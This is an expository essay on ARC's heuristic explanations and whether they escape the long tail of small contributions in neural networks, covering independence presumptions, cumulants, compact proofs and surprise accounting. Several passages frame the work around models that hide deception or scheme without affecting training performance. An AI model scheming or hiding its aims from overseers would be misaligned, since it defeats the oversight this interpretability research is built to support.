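# Whether heuristic explanations escape the long tail of small contributions in neural networks

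## The long tail problem and the proposed way around it

The long tail of small contributions in a neural network consists of the many components and interactions that each affect a behaviour slightly but may matter together. It makes networks hard to explain because an account that has to describe every small effect may never end. Heuristic explanations are a proposed way around this problem, under development at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests. They are formal arguments that describe only the structure that makes a behaviour surprising and treat everything else as independent noise until someone points out more structure.

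Most explanations leave things out, so anyone offering one should have a reason to think the omissions are harmless. For a neural network, that reason is hard to give. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Rob Wiblin suggested to Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, that even if researchers came to understand 90% of what goes on in a model, deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%, and Nanda agreed.

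### What an explanation of a network consists of

A neural network is a long list of numbers and some simple arithmetic for turning an input, such as a question, into an output. The parameters are the numbers that stay the same for every input. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one number in the calculation affects another. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the outputs. The activations are the intermediate results, which the network computes anew for each input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation, but none of them is labelled with what it means.

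Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as examining activations and parameters to find out how a network computes its behaviour, whereas behavioural testing looks only at inputs and outputs. One of the paper's examples is a small two-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that receives the sequence A B C A B and predicts C. One component copies information about each symbol to the position after it. Another, called an induction head, uses the copied information to find what followed B last time. This explanation is mechanistic because it identifies the parts and what each one does, and a researcher can test it by removing a part and checking what breaks. In larger networks, the mechanism behind the same behaviour is more complicated.

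Researchers often score an explanation by the share of the network's performance that it recovers. They measure the network's loss, a number for how bad its predictions are, in three conditions: with the network intact, with the part under study knocked out, and with a reconstruction standing in for that part. The score is then

share recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss with part knocked out) ÷ (loss of intact network − loss with part knocked out)

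A score of 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the original part, and a score of 0 means it works no better than having nothing in its place. Barez and colleagues use a related measure for circuits, which are sets of connected components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, and that components outside it may still matter, for instance by handling edge cases.

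A number like that is hard to interpret. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few more readable features, and found designs that recovered more of the loss. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team asks "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" It could not tell from the error what the tool could do, and it saw no sign of the error going away. By then the team had largely given up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of narrower tasks with measurable results.

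### What sits in the missing share

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda explained the missing share using the trivial question of what sport Michael Jordan plays. The network retrieves the fact, but it probably also has a tendency to make "basketball" slightly likelier when the word "Jordan" appears, and another to favour basketball because it is a common sport. Another tendency may favour football, which is perhaps more popular, and yet another keeps the answer in English rather than Chinese. Nanda said that one would need all of these to claim full understanding. He compared this to knowing a person so well that one could attribute a 1% change in their talking speed to half an hour of lost sleep, and he called the list of such things "countless".

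As an invented example, suppose that the network's preference for "basketball" over the runner-up is a score of 10, and that this score is the sum of contributions from separate components. Twenty large components contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 8, and ten thousand small ones contribute 0.0002 each, for the remaining 2. A researcher who describes the twenty large components has covered 80% of the behaviour, at four percentage points per description. Each small component described after that adds 0.002 of a percentage point, so going from 80% to 90% takes 5,000 more descriptions, and going from 80% to 99% takes 9,500.

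The 80% also doesn't carry over to other inputs. If an oddly worded question reverses ten of the twenty large contributions, the large components cancel exactly, 4 against 4, and the answer depends entirely on the ten thousand small components that the researcher left out. Treating the score as a plain sum makes the problem easier than it may be. If the small components affect one another, there are nearly 50 million pairs of them to consider, in addition to triples.

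No one knows how many heuristics, or rules of thumb, neural networks actually use. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024) guesses that a network uses between a thousand and a million each time it processes an input.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes a similar complaint about the whole field, arguing that compressing a model into its core features loses the "long tail of edge cases", where the risks often are. A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) gave one answer: if you really understood 99.9% of a model, you could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another participant replied that even 99.9% would involve a very long list of heuristics, and that nobody knows what emerges from combining many things that individually make sense. A third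 doubted that any explanation so far had accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covered. Barez and colleagues give a much higher figure, but the two figures may not rest on the same test.

### The way around

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to stop trying to describe the tail. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a heuristic explanation as a best guess about some property of a network, based on the structure pointed out so far and a default assumption that there is no more. Structure here means any pattern in the weights or activations that would make the default guess wrong.

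People often reason this way. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but people expect it because they treat the digits as random. Similarly, when interpretability researchers find a curve-detecting neuron that feeds a later curve detector, they assume that no hidden "anti-curve" neuron cancels the effect unless someone finds one. A proof could not assume this, because it has to allow for every possible interaction between the parts. Because heuristic explanations rely on such assumptions, they are defeasible, meaning that further arguments can overturn them.

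In the invented network, a heuristic explanation would describe the twenty large components and summarize the ten thousand small ones, for example by their average size, treating the small ones as unrelated to each other. If someone then showed that three thousand of the small ones all switch on together at a particular phrase, ARC would add that fact and revise the estimate. Such an addition is called advice, a string that gives the estimating procedure information about this particular network's structure.

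An estimate of this kind has to be mechanistic in a stricter sense than interpretability researchers usually intend. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers gives the rule, which is never to assume that behaviour you have not seen looks like behaviour you have seen. The post's example is to estimate the average score of all the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose that, of 1,000 numbers checked, 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling extrapolates from these and puts the average at 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts at zero, on the presumption that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The 1,000 results count only for themselves, so the estimate moves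 to 40 divided by 2^30, which is practically zero.

According to the post, the estimator could be badly wrong if the scores turned out to be related. ARC holds that there would then be some argument that reveals the relation, and that one could give the estimator this argument as advice.

### Four premises

ARC spreads its case over several texts. Put together, the claim that heuristic explanations escape the long tail comes to this:

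1. Most small contributions have no joint structure that bears on the behaviour.
2. One can therefore estimate their combined effect without describing each of them.
3. Any departure from that estimate large enough to matter has an explanation, and it is possible to find the explanation at an affordable cost.
4. The search for explanations reaches the departures that matter for safety before its budget runs out.

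The word "joint" matters in the first premise because a single neuron cannot be deceptive, as the ARC post remarks, but the components could still produce deception through how they interact. The author therefore wants to break a network into "pieces that can't conspire against you", each of them simple and unrelated to the others. The second premise turns this into a calculation that relies on the presumption of independence, ARC's name for treating quantities as unrelated until someone shows a relation.

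In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director splits the third premise into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one side of the table, there is a reason, and in essentially every such case people have eventually found it. The director thinks this very likely holds for neural networks too. The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it was. Training finds behaviours by gradient descent, an automatic procedure that makes small adjustments to the weights, and ARC hopes to find explanations the same way. The director puts the chance of this at less than 50-50.

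Even if every departure took little effort to explain, that would not establish the fourth premise, because there could still be far too many of them. The search therefore needs a way to reach the dangerous ones in time, and performance is a poor guide to which those are. Scheming, where a model hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate, need not affect how well the model does in training. A comment in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* says the big extra challenge for heuristic explanations is to reliably explain scheming while spending no effort on all the other phenomena that are equally irrelevant to performance. In the text that introduced heuristic explanations, ARC says it hopes to have "searched thoroughly enough for structure".

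### What would count as escaping

"Escaping" the long tail could mean that the description is short. For the invented network, it would describe twenty components and summarize the rest in a line or two. A human reader would want this kind of understanding, but Nanda thinks it is out of reach.

A weaker result would be a description no larger than the network itself. It might list all ten thousand small components, and people might never read it, but an algorithm could use it. ARC accepts explanations of this size, though the limit still rules out longer ones, such as a list of every pair of small components.

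The remaining possibility is an accurate estimate, whatever the length of the description behind it. A short description such as "twenty components plus noise" gives a wrong answer if the noise is not really noise. A huge description might give the right answer but require more computation than anyone can carry out, so an estimate is useful only if it is feasible to compute.

ARC's recent work aims mainly at accurate estimates, while its earlier plans put more weight on recognising when a network does well for unusual reasons. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, proposed finding the features that explain a model's good performance on trusted data, then raising an alarm if those features fail to explain its performance on a new input. If the explanation omitted the tail, an ordinary answer that depended on small contributions could set off the alarm. ARC has now mostly set that project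 aside and works instead from the matching sampling principle, which Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) presents as a conjecture that a mechanistic algorithm can estimate anything at least as well as one can by running a network on random inputs. The principle doesn't limit the length of the explanation or require that anyone be able to read it.

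## When small contributions cancel and when they add up

Ten thousand small effects can nearly cancel, or they can add up to more than all the large effects in a network. Which happens depends on how the small effects vary together. A heuristic explanation relies on the presumption of independence wherever nobody has pointed out a relation between effects, instead of measuring how every pair varies together.

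### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the default for quantities, such as the activations in a network. If you can estimate the averages of X and Y but know nothing about how the two are related, you estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]

where E stands for the average over all inputs. For events, the same default is to multiply the probability of A by the probability of B to estimate how likely it is that both happen.

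The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x being prime gives no information about x + 2, then both are prime with probability about 1/ln² N, and there should be about N/ln² N twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate is a little too low. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

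The same calculation is badly wrong for x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/ln² N prime pairs and gives a probability of 100% that there are infinitely many. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes.

Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish chance from defeasibility. The twin-prime estimate for the range from 10,000 to 10,100 is about one pair, and finding none or two would just be chance. The probabilities in a heuristic argument cover this kind of variation, but not the possibility that someone later notices a relation the argument missed, which is how an estimate of 100% can be wrong.

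Many components of a neural network read the same input, which is an obvious source of relations between them. The paper gives a small example, a logic circuit with three random input bits in which two AND gates share an input. If you treat the gates as independent, the circuit should output 1 about 47% of the time, but the true figure is 25%.

### Ten thousand small terms

As an invented example, take N = 10,000 terms that each average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of δ = 0.001. The variance of their sum is the square of the sum's typical size. To get it, add up the variances of the single terms and the covariances of all the pairs. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, this comes to

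variance of the sum = Nδ² + N(N − 1)ρδ² = Nδ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The first part has 10,000 entries and the second has almost 100 million (counting each pair in both orders), so a very small ρ can matter.

| Correlation between any two terms | Typical size of the sum |
|---|---|
| about −0.0001 (exactly −1/9,999) | 0 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1 (perfectly aligned) | 10 |

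In the earlier invented network, the preference for "basketball" had a score of 10. Noise of size 0.1 would be harmless, noise of size 1 would matter only when the decision was close, and noise of size 10 could overturn the answer. A correlation of 0.01 between neurons is enough to raise the noise from 0.1 to 1, even though most researchers would call two neurons with that correlation unrelated.

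You can't tell these cases apart by looking at one term, because in every row of the table each term averages zero and has a typical size of 0.001. Looking at one pair of terms hardly helps either, because it takes about 40,000 inputs to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero with any confidence. The cases differ in how all the terms vary together, and this is easiest to see in the total, which is ten times larger than it would be if the terms were uncorrelated.

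The joint structure can also be much simpler than a list of pairs. A correlation of 0.01 can come from a common cause, such as a signal for the topic of the question, that accounts for 1% of each term's variance. The common cause then contributes 1.0 to the typical size of the sum, while the remaining variation in the ten thousand terms contributes 0.1. An explanation that includes the common cause and treats the rest as independent gets the size of the sum right, and it needs one extra fact rather than 50 million covariances. This case is favourable for ARC, but it depends on the correlations having a few causes that someone can find.

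### Cumulants

For two quantities, the error in the presumption of independence is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is the definition of their covariance. Relations among three or more quantities need something more general. Christiano and colleagues use joint cumulants, written κ. The cumulant of a single quantity is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. The cumulant of three is whatever remains of the average product after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for:

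κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

Higher orders follow the same pattern. The average product of n quantities is a sum over all the ways of dividing them into groups, and each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. If some of the quantities are independent of the others, the cumulant of the whole set is zero. If the quantities jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), all cumulants of third order and higher are zero.

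Covariances alone can miss dependence among three variables. Let X and Y be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z be their product. Each of the three averages zero, and any two are independent, so every covariance between them is zero. But any two determine the third, because XYZ is always +1. This dependence appears in their joint third cumulant, which is 1.

The paper generalizes the presumption of independence by assuming that a cumulant is zero unless someone has pointed it out. An explanation can then be a list of the cumulants to track. Ten thousand components have 167 billion triples, so tracking every cumulant soon becomes impossible, and the method's usefulness depends on whether nearly all of them can be left at zero.

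Higher cumulants can matter even when the variance looks normal. Suppose the ten thousand terms are each +0.001 or −0.001, with independent signs on almost every input, but on one input in a million they all have the same sign. The correlation between any two terms is then one in a million, and the standard deviation of the sum rises by only half a percent. But on the rare input the sum is 10 or −10, a hundred times its usual size. An estimator that tracked only covariances would miss this. The fourth cumulant reflects it because fourth powers give extreme values much more weight, and the average fourth power of the sum is more than thirty times that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

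Setting everything else to zero can also give impossible answers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z. If you set the unknown covariance of X and Z to zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, but the average of a square cannot be negative. X and Z must be correlated, because both are so strongly correlated with Y. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42.

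So the instruction to "treat the rest as independent" is incomplete, because the structure that an explanation describes has consequences for the part it leaves out, and the default needs to account for them. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, including agreement with anything already proved, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. They considered cumulant propagation, their own method for carrying cumulants through a calculation, inadequate for this reason.

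### What a proof has to allow for

In the earlier curve detector example, the first neuron feeds the second through a five-by-five grid of weights. The Alignment Research Center points out that studying this grid cannot guarantee how the second neuron behaves, because the second neuron has other inputs and a proof would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" among them.

Researchers could look for a correlation by recording the neurons' activations on a few thousand images. ARC would not accept this as a mechanistic argument, because its rule against extrapolating from samples also applies to correlations. Even if two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 inputs, the rule doesn't allow researchers to infer that they are correlated in general. ARC uses the presumption of independence in place of both proof and sampling.

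In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of doing without such a presumption. With funding from ARC, they trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of k numbers, each between 0 and 63, with k = 4 in the main experiments. Each model has one layer and one attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each number in the input and copies information from the numbers according to those weights. They found that the models give more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number with the most weight to the output.

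They used this understanding to prove that a model is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. They had to assume the worst about any parts of the model they couldn't explain, so they set those parts to the values that would most reduce the model's accuracy.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. A shorter "cubic" proof (its cost grows with the cube of the number of possible values) checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, in the worst possible order, and shows that success on these implies success on mixtures of them. It takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%. The researchers also tried 100 "sub-cubic" proofs, which rely more heavily on their account of how the model works.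 One of the better ones takes about 2^21 operations and guarantees at least 70.2%, while some of the others guarantee practically nothing.

The models are equally accurate whichever proof is used, so the guarantees fall because of possible errors that the proofs could not rule out. This is clearest in the calculation that decides how much weight each number gets, which multiplies four matrices (tables of parameters). The product is very simple, because its main pattern, "larger numbers get more weight", is about 600 times stronger than the next one. When the researchers multiplied everything out, they could see that the rest was small. To save work, they tried simplifying each matrix separately and putting a limit on the combined error, but that limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the guarantee worthless.

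The reason is the same as in the table of correlations. Each number in a product of two of these matrices is typically a sum of 32 smaller products. With random signs, the sum would be between five and six times as large as one of them. The quick limit ignores the signs, so it has to allow for a sum 32 times as large, as if all the errors had the same sign. The next multiplication inflates this figure further. In Gibson, Gross and colleagues' talk *Compact Proofs* (2024), one slide compares several ways of calculating an upper limit on the largest difference between two entries in the same row of such a product. The exact value is about 1.8. Applying the quick limit to part of the product gives about 5.7, and applying it at every step gives about 97.

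Proving that the errors do not line up might fix this, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that people could understand for why they don't. Christiano and colleagues make a related point using a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 with no apparent pattern. They consider the claim that at every point after the first hundred outputs, more than 1% of the outputs so far are 1s. This is almost certainly true, since it could fail only if the function had some special structure. But a proof would also need some special structure, so if the function has none, the claim is true but impossible to prove.

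The weak guarantees still have an advantage. A guarantee of 70.2% would hold even if someone had deliberately arranged the unexplained parts to do as much damage as possible. An estimate based on independence lacks this protection, and deliberate arrangement is close to what people fear from a deceptive model.

### The estimate for the same design

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) presents ARC's alternative for a model of the same design that takes ten numbers. This alternative estimates the model's soft accuracy, the average probability the model gives to the correct answer, on sequences of ten different numbers.

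Wu first fixes which number is the largest and multiplies out the matrices, so the raw score that determines each number's weight is exact. After a step that makes every score positive, the largest number's weight is its score divided by the total for all ten. For each possible last number in the sequence, Wu applies the presumption of independence to the largest number's score and the other nine. They are not quite independent, because the ten numbers must all be different. Wu then estimates how strongly the model favours each possible answer, which is a sum of four parts that Wu also treats as independent. Throughout, Wu replaces the full distribution of each quantity with ten representative values. The whole calculation takes about three seconds.

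The estimate for the fully trained model is 0.99992, and the true soft accuracy is 0.99990. Wu also tested 100 copies of the model with random noise added to every parameter. For these, the estimate was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

| | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (Gross and colleagues) | 0.9992 | 0.9988 |
| Guarantee from the cubic proof | 0.9531 | 0.914 |
| Guarantee from a sub-cubic proof | 0.702 | 0.674 |
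| True soft accuracy (Wu) | – | 0.99990 |
| ARC's estimate of soft accuracy (Wu) | – | 0.99992 |

The figures for the proofs are averages over many models, while Wu's are for a single model, and soft accuracy is a different measure from accuracy. Even so, the estimate is much closer to the true value than the figures from any of the shorter proofs.

The close match is less impressive as a test of independence. When a model is almost perfect, an estimator that always answered "100%" would be off by only 0.01 percentage points. The estimated failure rate is 0.008% and the true rate is 0.010%, so the estimate is a fifth too low. The damaged copies are a harder test, and the errors on them tend to go in one direction. Some of this may come from using only ten representative values, since Wu found that using more consistently lowered the estimate. The rest could come from correlations that the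 calculation ignores. In the method's favour, Wu points out that it has few adjustable settings and that these were chosen without using its results.

This estimate also doesn't address the errors that piled up in the shorter proofs because they avoided multiplying out the matrices. Wu multiplies them out, so the computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, much as in the cubic proof. The result therefore shows that averages can replace worst cases in the later steps. It doesn't show whether assuming independence would have given a good estimate of the errors across four separately simplified matrices, which is closer to what a large network would require. ARC's *AlgZoo* extends the challenge to other trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

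### The default in number theory

Mathematics offers cleaner tests, because a proof sometimes settles whether the default was right. One test concerns the scores from ARC's example, known as the Liouville function, which are +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd number. If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the variance formula implies that the first N of them should add up to roughly the square root of N. For the numbers up to 2^30, that is about 33,000, compared with about a billion if all the scores were the same.

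The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed, is equivalent to the sum growing no faster than the square root of N, apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of N. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. The coin-flip argument had already given the right size for the sum in a few lines.

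Alignment Research Center researchers note that uncorrelated scores would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. This holds only in the limited sense that the total is as small as it would be for uncorrelated scores. The scores are not fully independent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so the score of 2n is always the opposite of the score of n. Even for numbers without such a link, such as n and n + 1, the hypothesis does not establish that the scores are unrelated. The default assumption of no correlation therefore gave the right total despite being wrong about particular pairs. That is encouraging for anyone who needs only the total, but the assumption would not help with a question about n and 2n.

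Christiano and colleagues also describe one equation where the presumption of independence succeeds and one where it fails. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no positive whole numbers satisfy a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. The presumption suggests there are infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

The heuristic fails for the equation a³ + b³ = c³. Treating "is a sum of two cubes" and "is a cube" as independent again predicts infinitely many solutions, with about three among the numbers up to a million, but there are none. This is because an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and more careful work shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are no solutions. Taking this into account lowers the estimated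 probability of a solution from 100% to 0%.

Christiano and colleagues say that the identity is much easier to notice than Fermat's last theorem is to prove, but still far from obvious. A search for solutions would have given only a weak hint that there was an identity to find, because the estimate gave about a 5% chance of reaching a million without a solution.

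## Surprise accounting and which regularities it says to explain

The presumption of independence applies to whatever an explanation leaves out, but it doesn't determine how much to leave out. To decide that, the Alignment Research Center proposes surprise accounting, which scores explanations in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The default estimate for a³ + b³ = c³ gave about a 5% chance of no solutions up to a million, so finding none carries about 4.3 bits.

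The score has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation measures how much has to be true of the network for the explanation to fit it. Anything that already follows from the rest of the explanation adds no surprise. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. A lower total is better, so a detail is worth including only if it removes more surprise than it adds.

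Gross and colleagues faced a similar trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee. They measured length in arithmetic operations and strength as a percentage of accuracy, so their work couldn't settle how much extra length a stronger guarantee is worth. Surprise accounting measures both sides of its trade-off in bits, so they can be added.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

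ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight TRUE/FALSE inputs. Its top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs and combine them in pairs through seven gates (four, then two, then one), and a final gate combines the two results. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is. Some wires have a NOT gate, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

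There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and without an explanation each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

A very simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs has log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise. Together the outputs have 106.25 bits, and adding the 1 bit for the explanation gives a total of 107.25.

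The next regularity is in the NOT gates. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that carry the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits, one per pair.

The NOT pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. At the inputs, the paired signals are opposites, with a correlation of −1. After a pair of gates, they stay opposite if one gate is an AND and the other is an OR, and are on average uncorrelated if both gates are of the same kind. Someone who doesn't know the gates has to treat these cases as equally likely, so the correlation halves at each of three layers and is −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE then falls from 25% to about 21.9%, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17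 bits, which is hardly better than before.

The last regularity is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes 7 more bits, and it means the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half therefore always outputs TRUE, so the final OR gate does too, and no surprise is left.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
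|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR gate, NOT pattern and AND/OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. The AND/OR pattern on its own would take 7 bits and save nothing, because without the NOT pattern we don't know how the signals in the two halves are related. Together they take 22 bits and save 106. Scoring regularities one at a time can therefore miss a valuable combination, just as checking pairs of coin flips missed the dependence among three. If the NOT pattern had saved a tenth of a bit less, a search that accepted only immediate improvements would have stopped at 107 bits.

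In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that its output looks random. ARC expects that no explanation of a circuit that computes one would do better than treating the output as random.

### When to stop looking

A total of 23 bits is far below 256, but a lower total may be possible. To test for this, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

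In the example, ARC knows the answer because the post's author built the circuit, choosing the top half at random, making the bottom half its exact opposite, and joining them with an OR gate. This required 23 two-way choices to be right: the final gate, seven pairs of gates and 15 pairs of wires. A random circuit of the same shape would get them all right about once in 8 million (2²³) tries. The explanation's surprise equals the amount the construction put in, so there should be nothing further to find.

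Nobody has such a recipe for a trained network. ARC has nevertheless applied the test to a network with ten parameters that has to indicate the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the network's two output scores equals one coefficient times the first number minus another coefficient times the second.

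They then counted the facts their explanation needed. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters took 14 bits. In four of the regions, they only had to check which coefficient was larger, which took another 4 bits in total. In the other two, the network is accurate only because the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,000. Checking a match that close takes 11 bits, so these two regions took 22 bits. The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains, because the explanation also predicts the error rate.

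ARC says 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimization, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It defines full understanding as an explanation whose total surprise is no more than the bits of optimization used to select the network, and is fairly comfortable saying it has reached this for the ten-parameter network.

The qualifier "plausibly" is needed because nobody measured the optimization. ARC does give an upper limit on it, the number of bits in the weights. At 32 bits per parameter, the limit for this network is 320 bits, eight times the size of the explanation, so an explanation could be several times longer than necessary and still be within that limit.

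The limit does rule out some explanations. Checking every region separately is feasible with ten parameters, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a much deeper network, a region-by-region explanation would take far more bits than the weights contain, so ARC would not count it as understanding.

ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but it has failed to do the same for one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers found roles for five of its 16 neurons, such as tracking the largest number so far or the largest when one position is left out. Most of the other eleven have denser connections. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and the researchers have not dealt with the approximation errors, which matter more as the neurons become more complex. So even for a network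 this small, the best available explanation leaves a residual that it doesn't estimate accurately.

### A thousand small regularities

Suppose a network has a thousand small regularities, and describing each one takes 10 bits, roughly the number needed to pick out one item among a thousand. If each regularity reduces surprise by 12 bits, describing all of them takes 10,000 bits and removes 12,000 bits of surprise, so they all belong in the explanation. If each reduces surprise by 8 bits, none belongs, even though omitting them leaves 8,000 bits of surprise unexplained.

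Surprise accounting shortens a list of regularities only if an entry takes more bits to describe than it saves, or if a shorter description covers many entries together. The ten thousand correlated terms in the earlier example had a single common cause, so one entry for that cause would replace millions of covariances. If a thousand regularities have nothing in common, the list still has to include a separate entry for each.

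The number of bits an entry saves also depends on how many inputs the explanation has to account for. In the circuit, every improvement counted 256 times, once for each input. ARC notes that total surprise is very similar to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models. That criterion adds ½ log₂ n bits for each adjustable number in a model, where n is the number of data points. The following table applies this penalty to a hypothetical tendency that makes each output more predictable by 0.0001 bits.

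| Number of inputs | Cost of describing the tendency (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 10 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 20 | 100 million |

An explanation scored on a thousand inputs should leave the tendency out, but one scored on a million should include it. With a trillion inputs, including it removes millions of times as much surprise as it adds. Language models train on trillions of words, so an explanation scored on all of them should include almost every real tendency, however slight. That would cover most of the many influences Nanda described for the word "basketball".

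ARC might avoid this by explaining something narrower. A reader asked where the statement to be explained would come from in practice, since nobody can check every input. The post's author suggested using sampling and looking for the best explanation of a claim such as "the network does this bad thing less than once in a million times", or of the network's average loss. The author expected that explaining the loss would encourage rich explanations of the network's general behaviour.

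It is less clear how many bits a small tendency would then save. A low loss is one number, but it can be very surprising, because a network with random weights would almost never achieve it. Splitting that surprise among thousands of tendencies requires rules for turning an estimate of a single number into bits. It also requires deciding whether to penalize an explanation for its length, the information gained by checking it, or the computation it requires. ARC calls surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details". For a long tail of entries that each save about as many bits as they add, those details could determine whether the explanation includes all of them or none.

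Memorized facts are an easier case. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments, so naming one of them takes about 15.6 bits. An entry recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" names two, so it takes about 31 bits. If every continuation would otherwise seem equally likely, the entry saves nearly 15.6 bits each time "Barack" appears, and by the third or fourth time it has saved more bits than it takes to record.

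A table of such entries is a poor explanation when the network has a general method. For a network that adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, a complete table has 10,000 entries. Each answer is one of 199 possibilities and takes about 7.6 bits, so the whole table takes about 76,000 bits. A description of how the network adds would probably be far shorter.

But there may be no general method for producing presidents' surnames or the capitals of countries. If no other explanation has a lower total surprise, then in ARC's view a lookup table is good enough. A long tail of memorized facts therefore stays in the explanation, with one entry per fact. Surprise accounting doesn't make this description short, though it can still keep the description from becoming longer than the network.

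### The choice of reference class

One reader asked why noticing the final OR gate takes only 1 bit. The author replied that this came from a somewhat arbitrary choice of reference class, the collection of circuits from which one imagines drawing at random. In the post's reference class, each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not.

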